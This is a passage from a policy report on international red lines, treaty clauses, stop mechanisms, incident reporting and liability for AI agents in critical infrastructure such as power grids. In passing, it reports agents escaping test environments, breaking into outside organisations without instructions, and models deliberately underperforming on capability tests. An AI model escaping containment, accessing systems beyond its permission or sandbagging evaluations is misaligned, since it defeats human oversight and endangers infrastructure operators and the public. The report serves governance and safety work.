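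The grid company therefore needs a fallback state for each job. CISA recommends mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and thresholds for triggering them. For load balancing, a conventional controller could run alongside the agent and take over at once. For switching, the fallback might be to leave every breaker in its current position, which is safe unless the agent's last command was wrong. Manual control works only if staff have kept practicing it.

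A stop can also be too broad. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that a company that cannot see how far an AI incident extends may suspend far more than necessary. In a comparable case in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A grid agent that relied on either model and had no backup model would have stopped working. Pausing "similar agents" could likewise stop agents at many grid companies if they used the same product.

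The October practices call for checks that the monitoring, logging, permission limits and shutdown mechanism all function before an agent resumes work. Developers should also verify that the improved controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it. The grid company could feed the false sensor reading to the agent in a simulation and see whether it still tried to disconnect D.

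### Standards for identity and suspension

These controls are harder to apply when several companies and countries are involved. The controllers in C have to recognise the identity of an agent that the company in A built, and the data centre in B has to be able to process an order to suspend it. Technical standards can provide a common format for agent identities and suspension orders.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, launched a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents in July 2026, with the backing of 54 governments. The group's specifications feed into Study Group 17, which writes the ITU's security standards. The number of Study Group 17 work items on agents grew from eight to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update. Besides identity, the items cover monitoring of behaviour, auditable records and the ability to suspend agents. NIST's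 National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is working more narrowly on identity and authorisation, and has asked industry how existing standards could apply to agents.

It is unclear how well the resulting standards will suit power grids. CISA and its partners observed in December 2025 that international AI standards mostly fit office and internet systems, not operational technology. For instance, a suspension standard for online services might treat a stopped agent as safe, which would be wrong for an agent that balances load.

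Even a good standard leaves the main legal questions open. It can specify how to authenticate an agent, enforce its permissions and record its actions, but, as Biometric Update points out, it cannot establish who must comply, who inspects them or what penalty follows a failure. A message format also cannot establish who has the right to suspend the agent in the grid example. The World Bank has advised governments not to wait for the standards to mature before answering such questions. If C's government makes no rule, the grid company can buy an agent that supports the ITU's suspension function and never connect that function.

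## What should a red line for critical infrastructure prohibit?

Under voluntary guidance, a grid company can decide that connecting its agent's stop function costs too much. A red line would remove that choice, because it applies regardless of the expected benefit. Scientists and campaigners have proposed red lines for AI since 2024, but their proposals differ on what to forbid in critical infrastructure, and some omit it. The wording needs to allow automation that power grids have relied on for decades while still covering break-ins like those of 2026.

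### Infrastructure in the existing proposals

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) came out of a meeting of leading Chinese and Western scientists. It proposes that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its designers and regulators about any of this. The statement does not mention infrastructure, and its most relevant item concerns systems able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". That would presumably include an attack that blacked out a city, but it would not include a blackout caused by an authorised agent's mistake, because that isn't a cyberattack.

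The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* opened at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and has the support of more than 300 prominent people. It endorses no specific red line, but its organisers give examples. One would prohibit the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". They want this to cover at least mass scams that let novices steal login credentials, autonomous attacks that complete every step against well-defended infrastructure, and finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Another example, the "termination principle", would prohibit developing AI systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing meaningful control of them.

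*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, lists "Operating critical infrastructure without human oversight" among the uses to forbid. The article does not define oversight, and it presents personal views rather than the OECD's position.

The most detailed treatment is The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which summarises a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, held in London in December 2025. The 76 experts at the session discussed autonomous control of critical infrastructure as a separate topic. Their strictest proposal would deny advanced models direct control, so that "AI can recommend actions but can never execute them without human intervention". A looser one would "strictly limit or prohibit" autonomous control in sectors such as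 energy and water. The wording in the summary's annex is looser still and covers only control "without meaningful human intervention". These ideas had notable support in the session, but not full consensus.

Infrastructure may since have become a lower priority. The organisers of the Global Call report that the same six risks came up at all their workshops, including the one in London. The six include offensive cyber capabilities but not AI control of infrastructure. In September 2026, the two groups that manage the campaign put a different issue in the headline of the *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026), which urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.

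### Where the deadline stands

The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines and have them working, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers' next steps were more modest, with either the General Assembly inviting negotiations or a group of willing states launching them by the end of the year. Neither appears to have happened by early December.

The framework for managing AI risks that UN Secretary-General António Guterres requested in November is no further along. He asked governments to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, and wants them to finish within a year. Even if they do, the framework will arrive almost a year after the deadline, and it may not prohibit anything.

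The Paris Call, which French President Emmanuel Macron announced on 9 November, comes closer in substance. Developers that sign it promise mechanisms for interrupting their models. Two weeks later, Macron said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access, according to dpa-AFX. But the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, the French AI safety centre that helps run the Global Call, objects that the text lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

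Of the opportunities listed in The Future Society's summary, the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December is the last before the deadline. Leaders could endorse a principle there, but they could hardly negotiate definitions and enforcement in two days, so the deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

### Uses and behaviours

A red line can prohibit certain uses of an AI system or certain behaviours of the system itself. The OECD.AI article illustrates this with surveillance. A ban on the use would stop a city from monitoring its streets with AI, even though the system could do it. A ban on the behaviour would require developers to build an agent that never tracks the neighbours, even if its user tells it to. The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise describes unacceptable behaviours as actions an AI system must not take, whether or not a human asked for them.

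Critical infrastructure needs red lines on both the uses of AI and the behaviours of AI systems. A ban on certain uses fits when a grid company installs an agent, because a person has decided to use it. It does not fit when an agent breaks into a network that nobody told it to enter, because there is no use to forbid. The ban clause in the Council of Europe's AI convention has the same problem. The two categories are easy to confuse. The Global Call, for example, lists the release of cyberoffensive agents under behaviours, although it is a company that releases them.

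Whether a red line bans a use or a behaviour affects who has to prove what. An inspector can enforce a ban on a use by visiting the control room and checking what the agent is connected to. For a ban on a behaviour, the OECD.AI article would require developers to show beforehand, with high confidence, that their system will not cross the line. According to the article, developers of today's language models probably could not do this, because nobody can fully explain why such a model acts as it does, and people keep finding prompts that get around its safeguards. A behavioural red line, if applied strictly, might therefore keep every current agent out of critical infrastructure.

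A developer may be unable to show what an agent will try to do, but it could more easily prove that the agent is contained, for example by showing that a test network has no route to the internet. An independent party would still have to check this, because the developers in several of the 2026 incidents believed their test environments were closed.

### Four tests for a prohibition

Four candidates emerge from these proposals and from the incidents. A red line could prohibit:

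- control of an essential service without human oversight
- control of a safety-critical function without an independent means of stopping the agent
- release of agents able to disrupt infrastructure without adequate safeguards
- unauthorized access by an agent, whatever its goal

Each proposed red line should be worded clearly enough for two inspectors to agree on whether it has been breached, and an outsider should be able to observe a breach. It should not ban things that are useful and reasonably safe, or allow a company to comply on paper while leaving the danger in place.

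To make a red line clear, the OECD.AI article suggests first marking what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. In the grid example, an agent that only reads sensor data is clearly acceptable, while one that can cut off country D and that nobody can stop is clearly unacceptable. An agent that adjusts supply within fixed limits lies in between, and the four candidates treat it very differently.

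### Control without human oversight

One reason for this prohibition is the risk of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Participants in The Future Society's session argued that no safeguard can stop all of them. If a model controls a power grid, a successful jailbreak gives an attacker control of physical equipment. A model that only makes recommendations is safer, as long as the person receiving them checks them.

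"Oversight" can mean anything from approving every command to reading a monthly report. The strictest version, under which AI never executes an action without human intervention, is much clearer, but power grids sometimes need a response faster than a person can intervene.

A protective relay and its breaker typically disconnect a short-circuited high-voltage line in about a tenth of a second. If a large power station fails, the grid's frequency drops and reserves have to make up the missing power. In continental Europe, Regulation (EU) 2017/1485 requires the first automatic reserve to deliver in full within 30 seconds. A second automatic reserve then has five minutes under European grid operators' standard trading terms, and reserves that staff activate manually have 12.5 minutes.

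Suppose an engineer needs two minutes to check a second sensor and approve a command. This is 1,200 times as long as the relay takes and four times the limit for the first reserve. Even where there is more time, the number of commands would make approval impractical. A controller that sends power stations a new instruction every four seconds sends 21,600 a day.

| What acts | Time available | What human control can mean |
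|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | About 0.1 seconds | Engineers choose the settings, test them and review each operation afterwards |
| First automatic reserve | Up to 30 seconds | Staff set limits in advance and can take a faulty unit out of service |
| Second automatic reserve | Up to 5 minutes | A supervisor watches and can interrupt, but does not approve each instruction |
| Manual reserves | Up to 12.5 minutes | A person decides on each activation |
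| Planned switching | Often hours | A person approves each step and can consult the neighbouring grid |

A rule that required human approval for every automatic action would outlaw ordinary relays and reserves. The proposal in The Future Society's summary avoids this because it covers only "advanced AI models", but a legislator would have to define that term. If the definition were as broad as the AI Act's, a company that replaced a conventional controller with a small machine-learning program might need a person to approve commands that the old controller issued without approval.

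The false overload in the grid example falls in one of the slower bands. A power line heats up gradually, so staff can often tolerate a moderate overload for several minutes, but they have to leave a short circuit to the relay. An engineer would probably have had time to call the control room in D. It is reasonable to require approval for that decision, but not for every command.

A company could also evade the prohibition by paying someone to click "approve" all day. In the same session, participants discussing military AI warned that it will always be difficult to verify whether a person has reviewed a decision or rubber-stamped it. Another way to evade the prohibition would be to have the agent send "recommendations" to a conventional program that carries them out automatically.

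### Control without an independent stop

This prohibition allows automation at any speed, provided there is a way to stop the agent. The termination principle in the Global Call is similar. Stopping an agent abruptly can itself endanger a grid, so a rule for infrastructure also has to require a fallback state.

The most important word is "independent". A stop is independent if it works without the agent's cooperation. One example is a switch that cuts the agent's connection to the breakers and that the agent has no credentials to operate. A stop command that the agent has to process is not independent. Two engineers who inspected the wiring and permissions would usually agree on whether a stop was independent.

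An inspector can also test compliance with this red line by asking the grid company to stop the agent during an exercise and checking whether the equipment enters its fallback state. The other candidates can't be tested as directly before something goes wrong.

The prohibition would ban little that a careful engineer would want to build, but it would cost money because companies would have to maintain a conventional controller or trained staff who can take over. A small water company might find this harder to afford than a national grid.

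A company could still evade the rule by classifying a function as not safety-critical, or by keeping a shutdown mechanism that works in exercises but that nobody dares to use. Staff might hesitate in an emergency if stopping the agent meant an hour of reduced supply. Regularly stopping the agent during normal operation would show whether the company can operate without it.

The rule has two larger gaps. In the grid example, the agent opens the breakers before anyone has a reason to stop it, so even a stop that works perfectly does not prevent the blackout. The rule also does nothing about intruders, because a grid company cannot install a stop on another company's agent.

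### Release of agents that can disrupt infrastructure

A ban on release applies before attackers or careless users get hold of a dangerous agent. This matters most for open models, which a developer cannot take back once others have copied them.

Neither "adequate safeguards" nor "uncontrolled", the word used in the Global Call's version, answers the main question. "Able to disrupt" is also hard to apply, because tests in simulated networks are an imperfect guide to what an agent could do to a real power company. The criterion about exploiting flaws faster than defenders can fix them depends on the defenders as well as the agent, so the same agent could be legal in a country whose utilities update their software promptly and illegal in one where they don't.

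A broad reading would cover most capable coding agents, including those that infrastructure operators use to find flaws in their own systems. It would also cover the agent in the grid example, which needs no hacking skill to disrupt the grid because the company has given it access to the breakers.

Developers can evade the ban most easily by not releasing the agent. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI never planned to release the main model. Tests of ability can also fail if a model deliberately underperforms, and participants in The Future Society's session said advanced systems had already done this.

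### Unauthorized access, whatever the goal

Cybercrime law covers access without right only when a person acted intentionally. A red line could prohibit such access regardless of intent, so it would not matter that the agents at Hugging Face were trying to find out how a test was scored.

In most cases it is clear whether an agent has permission. An agent that uses stolen credentials does not, while one that a power company uses to test its own defences does. Public websites are harder to judge, since an agent may ignore a site's terms of use without getting past any barrier. The Australian agent that changed a gym's waiting list went beyond its user's permission, but this is too minor to count as violating an international red line, so the prohibition has to be limited to important systems.

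Break-ins leave traces that investigators can check, both in the victim's network and in the developer's records. But someone has to look for them.

An agent has no legal duties, so the rule must bind whoever runs it. If a breach depended on what the company knew, a company with poor monitoring would have an advantage. Counting every intrusion as a breach would remove that advantage, but it would also put a company that had taken all reasonable precautions in breach. One solution is to count every intrusion as a breach and make only the penalty depend on the company's precautions.

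Six large US technology companies have already promised something similar. According to a White House statement quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), they will announce by 31 December a roadmap for controls to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". "Unexpected" is a weaker standard than "unauthorized", because after the summer of 2026 a developer might well expect its agent to try to leave a test environment without having authorized it to do so.

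The table compares the four candidates.

| Prohibited | Clarity | Observability | Over-breadth | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control without human oversight | Poor, unless it means approval of every action | Inspectors can see that someone approved, but not whether they checked | Severe if every action needs approval | Easy, through rubber-stamping |
| Control without an independent stop | Good, once the law defines "independent" | Good, because inspectors can test the stop | Low, but small operators face real costs | Possible, by reclassifying functions or never using the stop |
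| Release of agents able to disrupt infrastructure | Poor, because "able" and "adequate" are open | Partial, through tests before release | High, because defenders need the same abilities | Easy, by using the agent only internally |
| Unauthorized access, whatever the goal | Good for break-ins, weaker for public websites | Good afterwards, if victims and developers keep records | High, unless limited to important systems | Possible, by not looking for intrusions |

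### The nuclear precedent

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Global Call cites this as evidence that rivals can agree on a red line. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres made the same demand at the Security Council on 24 November 2026.

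The presidents' statement concerned only one decision and left both countries free to use AI in early warning, communications and maintenance. They did not have to define an AI agent or agree on how much autonomy is too much. The example in the Global Call goes further by adding "critical command-and-control decisions", a phrase that the two governments could interpret very differently. Broader subjects have proved harder to agree on. In November, governments discussing autonomous weapons agreed only to two more years of talks, without a commitment to binding limits.

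A red line for infrastructure can copy this approach by naming a specific act or condition instead of covering all AI in a sector. But the precedent does not show that agreement would be easy. Neither president gave up anything he was known to want, and the statement was not a treaty and could not be verified. A grid operator, in contrast, saves money by automating and switches equipment on and off every day. It is also usually a company, not a head of state, so governments would have to bind it through national law.

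### Objections to red lines

Some red lines are too vague to enforce. The OECD.AI article concedes this about "power-seeking", since an agent that asks for more computing power to finish a task is also gaining power in a sense. The article describes self-replication as easier to define because it involves identifiable actions. Opening a breaker and entering a network are also identifiable actions, so vagueness is a stronger objection to terms like "oversight" and "adequate safeguards" than to red lines in general.

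The economic objection is stronger. The Future Society notes that some governments may hesitate to impose strict limits because adopting AI slowly in infrastructure can cause major economic and social harm. Slow adoption can also reduce safety if an agent would have noticed a fault that staff missed. These concerns are a strong reason not to require approval of every action, but a much weaker reason not to require an independent stop, which leaves the agent free to work as fast as the equipment allows.

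Red lines based on what a system can do may also become outdated quickly. In 2024, IDAIS proposed that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, and wanted tests for its red lines to be ready before systems came close to crossing them. Two years later, agents were breaking into real companies without instructions. The line may have been crossed before any government adopted it, though it is debatable whether the losses were serious enough to count. A rule about who may control a breaker, and under what conditions, does not depend on what the latest model can do. It would still need revision if, for example, agents began to share control of a grid and it became unclear which one to stop.

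A more fundamental objection follows from how Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, defines red lines. It reserves them for harms that are inherent in a system's purpose and that no safeguard can prevent, rather than harms that better design or oversight can reduce. Balancing a power grid is a legitimate purpose, and good design reduces the danger. On this view, governments should regulate grid agents and keep red lines for uses such as social scoring. The reply is that the prohibition would apply to a dangerous condition, not to the purpose. A more accurate model makes an emergency less likely, but its accuracy doesn't help once an emergency occurs and nobody can stop the agent.

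### The wording that survives best

No single candidate covers both an agent that the grid company installed and one that broke in. The independent stop does best for installed agents, and the ban on unauthorized access does best for intruders if it is limited to operational technology. Together they could read:

> No one may give an AI agent control of a safety-critical function in critical infrastructure unless people can stop the agent at any time by means it cannot influence, and stopping it puts the equipment into a tested fallback state. No one may run an AI agent that enters the operational technology of critical infrastructure without the infrastructure operator's permission, whatever the agent's goal.

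"No one" includes companies that train or test agents, and both sentences apply whether or not an agent has been released or sold. The drawback of limiting the ban to operational technology is that none of the documented break-ins of 2026 would have violated it, since no agent is known to have reached such equipment. A ban that also covered office networks would apply earlier in an intrusion, but it would treat access to a water company's newsletter list the same as access to its pumps. Ordinary law can deal with access to the newsletter list if legislators close the gap left by the requirement of intent.

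If an agent from a test in country A opened the breakers in C, the company running the test would have breached the red line, even though it never intended the agent to leave the test network. In the case of the faulty sensor, the blackout alone would not be a breach. A human decision before the agent cut off a neighbouring country would probably have prevented the blackout, but inspectors cannot reliably tell a real decision from a routine approval, so requiring one works better as a detailed safety duty than as a red line. But if the grid company had never connected the agent's stop function, it would have been in breach from the day it gave the agent access to the breakers.

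## What would a binding rule need to contain?

A ban on running agents without an independent stop would need further rules defining which equipment it protects, when the duties begin, who reports a break-in and who pays for the damage. A treaty could settle these questions for several countries at once. Because treaties bind states, most of its clauses would require governments to impose duties on companies through national law. The clauses here are illustrative, and their numbers are starting points for negotiation.

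In a 2024 article for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Pawlak and Géry proposed a global treaty on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It would mainly require governments to act, for example by adopting security standards, criminalising attacks and sharing information. Pawlak and Géry think governments are more likely to agree on such duties than on bans. Governments would also report on how they had implemented the treaty, and there would be a procedure for settling disputes. The proposal is about cyberattacks, so it would do little about an agent that a grid company had installed itself. But having many duties to act and few bans suits agents too, because most of what makes an agent safe is something a company has to build or practise.

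### Definitions and protected functions

A treaty that applied to everything each government calls critical would protect different things in each country. Pawlak and Géry would accept this variation for positive duties, letting each state choose which infrastructure those duties cover. They want prohibitions to be worded more precisely, and suggest defining forbidden acts by their effects on citizens and businesses. The following clause combines both approaches.

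> *Illustrative wording:* A "protected function" is the control of physical equipment that supplies electricity, gas, water, healthcare, transport or telecommunications, if its sudden loss could endanger many lives or cut off at least 100,000 people in any state. Each party shall designate the infrastructure operators that perform protected functions on its territory. An "AI agent" includes a group of agents that work together.

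The closest legal model is the EU's resilience directive, which also combines a common definition with national designation. Under this wording, the link to D would be a protected function even if C's government had designated nobody, because the definition includes harm in another state.

As Pawlak and Géry acknowledge, a definition based on effects only shifts the argument to which effects count. A threshold of 100,000 people is much more exact than one of "many lives". Negotiators need to worry less about governments designating too many companies, because having to supervise each one gives governments a reason to keep their lists short. Under an earlier EU directive, most member states identified fewer than 500 operators of essential services, while Finland identified almost 11,000 and then had to supervise them all.

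### When the duties begin

Most of the break-ins of 2026 happened before release. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal uses of advanced models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by 22 leaders, also mentions AI systems that circumvented testing safeguards. According to Biometric Update, one of its main requests is mandatory testing before deployment. But more testing gives agents more opportunities to escape unless the law also regulates the tests themselves.

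The rule could read, "These duties apply whenever anyone runs a highly capable agent that can send commands to a protected function, or that could reach an outside network if a single safeguard failed. They apply during training, testing and internal use as well as after release."

The single-failure test comes from nuclear engineering, where a safety system must still work if any one component fails. It would cover Anthropic's evaluations, in which one misunderstanding about the test environment gave the agents internet access. A laboratory could avoid the duties by adding a second, independent barrier, which would make the evaluation safer. The nearest legal model is the research exemption in the Council of Europe's convention, which ends when testing could interfere with human rights. The single-failure test would set a more precise threshold than "could".

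"Highly capable" is the hardest term to define. Computing power and test results are both imperfect measures, so the treaty could use both and set the exact figures in a technical annex.

### Confidential notice instead of a general licence

Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposed a way to regulate dangerous model releases in a paper published on 16 November 2026. According to Biometric Update, he argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat environment before any offence or reportable incident, so criminal law and incident reporting would come too late. He wants to add a preventive layer in which the provider confidentially notifies a regulator, assesses the risk, reduces it and gives different users different levels of access.

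OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing already provide differentiated access. They verify users' identities, monitor use and can revoke access, but each company sets its own criteria. Aspen Digital wants a public scheme with visible rules, including on eligibility. A power company's security team could then use a new model to find flaws in its own network before attackers had the same tool.

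Fusco rejects a general licensing regime because broad requirements before release would burden smaller developers and delay legitimate security research. Biometric Update reports that he would add duties only where serious cyber capability and foreseeable exposure are both present. He also argues that a risk rating should cover the model as companies will deploy it and be reviewed after updates or safeguard failures. A one-off licence would suit this approach poorly, since the same model may be harmless in an office but dangerous at a substation.

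Supporters of licensing can reply that a regulator who only receives notices cannot stop a dangerous release, and that nobody can recall an open model once it is released. Nuclear law requires a licence for each installation for similar reasons. But a voluntary scheme can become a licence in practice. In June, a US executive order called for a framework under which developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. The Center for American Progress contends that the scheme became "de facto licensing" after the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access.

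The clause should therefore specify exactly what the regulator may do.

> *Illustrative wording:* Before releasing an agent with serious cyber capabilities to users who could foreseeably use it against protected functions, the provider shall notify the national authority in confidence, assess and reduce the risk, and limit access accordingly. After 30 days, the provider may proceed without a permit. The authority may order a delay or further safeguards only for stated reasons that a court can review.

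The word "foreseeably" is difficult to apply because almost any network connected to the internet is exposed to some extent. Fusco's proposal also would not cover the agent in the grid example, which needs no hacking skill to cause a blackout. The treaty needs separate rules for the grid company that installs the agent.

### The prohibition and the conditions for permitted use

The prohibition combines the independent stop with the ban on unauthorized entry.

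A binding rule could read, "Each party shall prohibit anyone under its jurisdiction from giving an agent control of a protected function without an independent stop and a tested fallback state. It shall also prohibit anyone from running an agent that enters a protected function's operational technology without the infrastructure operator's permission, whatever the agent's goal."

The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires each member state to forbid people and companies on its territory to do what the convention forbids the state itself to do. A rule of this kind would need to specify whether a company's breach also puts its government in breach. If it did, few governments would join, because no regulator can prevent every violation. It is more realistic to hold a government responsible only if it fails to pass the required law or to make reasonable efforts to enforce it.

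An agent with a working stop can still open the wrong breaker, so the treaty also needs conditions for permitted use.

A binding rule could read: "An infrastructure operator may let an agent control a protected function only within limits that the agent cannot change. Before the agent takes an action that could cut off supply to another state, a person shall approve it after checking a measurement that does not come from the agent or its sensors. The annex shall list actions that are too fast for a person to approve."

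Article 14 of the AI Act is the closest model for the first sentence. For the second, Regulation (EU) 2017/1485 already requires European transmission companies to coordinate with their neighbours on measures that affect neighbouring grids. The main difficulty is the list of fast actions, because each entry removes a human check and companies save money when the list is longer. Negotiators could restrict the list to actions that must happen within a minute and require fixed limits or a conventional protective device for each one.

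### Providers, hosts and infrastructure operators

The AI Act gives no clear role to the host, the company that operates the computers an agent runs on. Yet the host can shut the agent down, and doing so may endanger the grid.

> The following wording is illustrative. Providers shall contain and monitor their agents during training and testing, and shall give buyers a working means of stopping them. Hosts shall verify and record who runs each highly capable agent on their computers. Before suspending an agent that controls a protected function, a host shall confirm with the infrastructure operator that the fallback is ready, unless waiting is more dangerous. Infrastructure operators shall test the means of stopping agents every six months. No contract may transfer these duties.

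Some providers have voluntarily accepted similar duties. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, companies that signed the Paris Call, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to provide early warnings and to shut down their systems when things go wrong. The sentence on contracts responds to an opposite trend. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider's updated terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

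The legal model for hosts is the Know Your Customer rule in banking, which requires banks to verify who their clients are. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the same comparison for agents in *How to Count AIs*. Hosts often rent computers to intermediaries who rent them out again, so the duty to verify has to apply at each step. A host usually cannot see what its customers' software does, and many customers would object if it could. The clause therefore requires a host to know who runs an agent, but not to inspect what the agent does.

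### National law and supervision

A treaty needs national authorities that can act on its rules.

> *Illustrative wording:* Within 18 months of joining, each party shall pass laws that impose these duties on companies. It shall ensure that an authority with no role in promoting the AI industry has the power to inspect agents, order changes and suspend their use. Each party shall publish a report on its measures every two years.

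The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety is the closest model. It requires its parties to maintain safety laws, inspections and enforcement, and to separate the regulator from bodies that promote nuclear energy.

Governments could also copy rules from American states. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. Bills in Congress would add ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

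If the treaty specifies too little, a government can comply by setting up an authority with two employees. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this weakness in an American proposal for mandatory evaluation before release. The government evaluator could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the evaluator's staffing. The 30-day notice period proposed above has the same weakness. Negotiators could let the authority extend the period once, but an understaffed authority might extend every notice period.

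### Notification of incidents and near misses

The Medicare case shows why the victim must be among those notified. The leading treaty on notification is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl, and which entered into force a month later.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety. The state responsible must notify the affected states "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then add information on its likely cause, how it may develop, and the release. Each state must also name a contact point, and the IAEA keeps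 its own open around the clock.

Much of this would work for agents. The state does not have to wait until it understands the cause, and it must also report accidents at private companies under its jurisdiction. A notice about an agent could list the accounts it used, the systems it reached and whether it was still running.

Other parts would work less well. "Forthwith" sets no deadline in hours, and each government judges for itself whether an accident could matter to a neighbour. Neighbours can also detect radioactivity themselves. Workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant noticed the fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. But the victim of a break-in by an agent may notice nothing. Neither of the organisations Anthropic managed to reach knew that it had been broken into. The duty must therefore begin with the company that ran the agent.

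A reporting rule could read, "A company that has reason to suspect its agent has entered another organisation's system without permission, or has contributed to the failure of a protected function, shall warn the affected organisation and the national authority. It shall do so within two hours if the agent may still be active or the failure continues, and otherwise within 24 hours. The authority shall notify every affected state within two hours of receiving the warning. Companies shall report near misses to the authority within 30 days."

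The reporting duty covers unauthorized entry into any organisation's system, although the prohibition protects only operational technology. Break-ins into ordinary systems are an early warning, and reporting burdens a company much less than a penalty does. In July 2026 the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, recommended reporting incidents within 72 hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). EU infrastructure law already requires first reports within 24 hours, but even that would be too slow for an active break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which spread within hours.

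If the 24-hour deadline had applied from 12 August, when OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, Services Australia would have learned of it four weeks earlier. A "reason to suspect" standard could move the date further back, because the deadline would run from when a competent company would have noticed the breach.

The threshold for reporting is hard to set. In 2022 the US Congress ordered CISA to define which cyber incidents infrastructure companies must report. CISA published a draft two years later and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. The EU explains its reporting duty for AI models partly through guidelines and the Code of Practice. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that neither binds companies or courts. A treaty could instead define reportable incidents in a binding annex with examples.

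Near misses need different treatment, because a company that fears a fine has a reason not to look for them. In American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA usually escape a penalty. The treaty could protect companies that report near misses in the same way, but only if they caused no harm and had not hidden earlier cases.

### Help for affected states

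A warning is of limited use to a country that cannot stop the agent on its own. In 1986, governments adopted a second nuclear convention, on assistance after an accident, which lets a state ask any other party for help. The other state must promptly say whether it can help, but it can refuse. A rule for agents should also require an answer, and it should require the other state to take a few basic steps.

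> *Illustrative wording:* When a party asks for help with an agent that threatens a protected function, the parties where the agent runs and where its provider is based shall answer within two hours. They shall order companies to preserve all records and to stop the agent if that is safe. The requesting party shall keep the records confidential and use them only to stop the agent, repair the harm and determine who is responsible.

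The phrase "if it is safe" will cause disputes. D may want the agent stopped immediately, while C depends on it to balance load. The treaty could let C's infrastructure operator decide for a fixed period, such as one hour, and then require the operator to switch to its fallback. Governments may also fear that a rival will invent an emergency to obtain a company's records, so the clause requires the records to be preserved immediately but leaves disclosure to a later procedure.

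Some countries will lack the staff to use any of these rights. Pawlak and Géry propose a treaty chapter on technical assistance and cite training projects under the Budapest Convention as a successful example. The chapter could also fund joint exercises in which control rooms in neighbouring countries practise responding to a blackout.

### Liability and remedy

After a blackout, a hospital in D could ordinarily sue for negligence. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, such claims generally require a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury and a causal connection between the failure and the injury. The hospital would have to prove all four against foreign companies that hold nearly all the evidence.

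Nuclear law avoids most of the problem. Under the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable without proof of fault, and victims do not have to find out which supplier made the defective part. The operator must carry insurance, and the law may limit the operator's total liability.

> A liability clause could read, "An infrastructure operator is liable, without proof of fault, for damage in another state caused by an agent it allowed to control a protected function. If the agent entered without permission, whoever ran it is liable instead. Companies whose agents acted together are jointly liable, and a company that pays may recover a fair share from the others. Victims may sue where the damage occurred. Companies liable under this clause shall carry insurance."

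Domestic law is moving in this direction but does not go as far. A California law stops companies that developed or used an AI system from blaming the technology in their defense. They may still argue that their conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share responsibility, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026). Dickinson Wright describes a US Senate bill under which companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability for hacking by those agents.

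The strongest objection is that the clause imposes stricter liability for agents than for other software. A grid company would be liable without fault if an agent misread a sensor, but perhaps not if a conventional program made the same mistake. The company might therefore keep the conventional program even where the agent was safer. Governments could reduce this distortion by applying the same liability to every automated controller of a protected function, though that would widen the treaty well beyond AI.

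Insurance is another problem, because a long blackout can cause more damage than any one insurer will cover. Keith reports that a panel in Washington discussed insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Under that American law, each nuclear operator buys private insurance, and all of them contribute if one accident costs more than the policy covers. For agents, the contributors could be large providers and hosts. But a careful company would then help pay for a careless one's accident, so each company's contribution should depend on its safety record.

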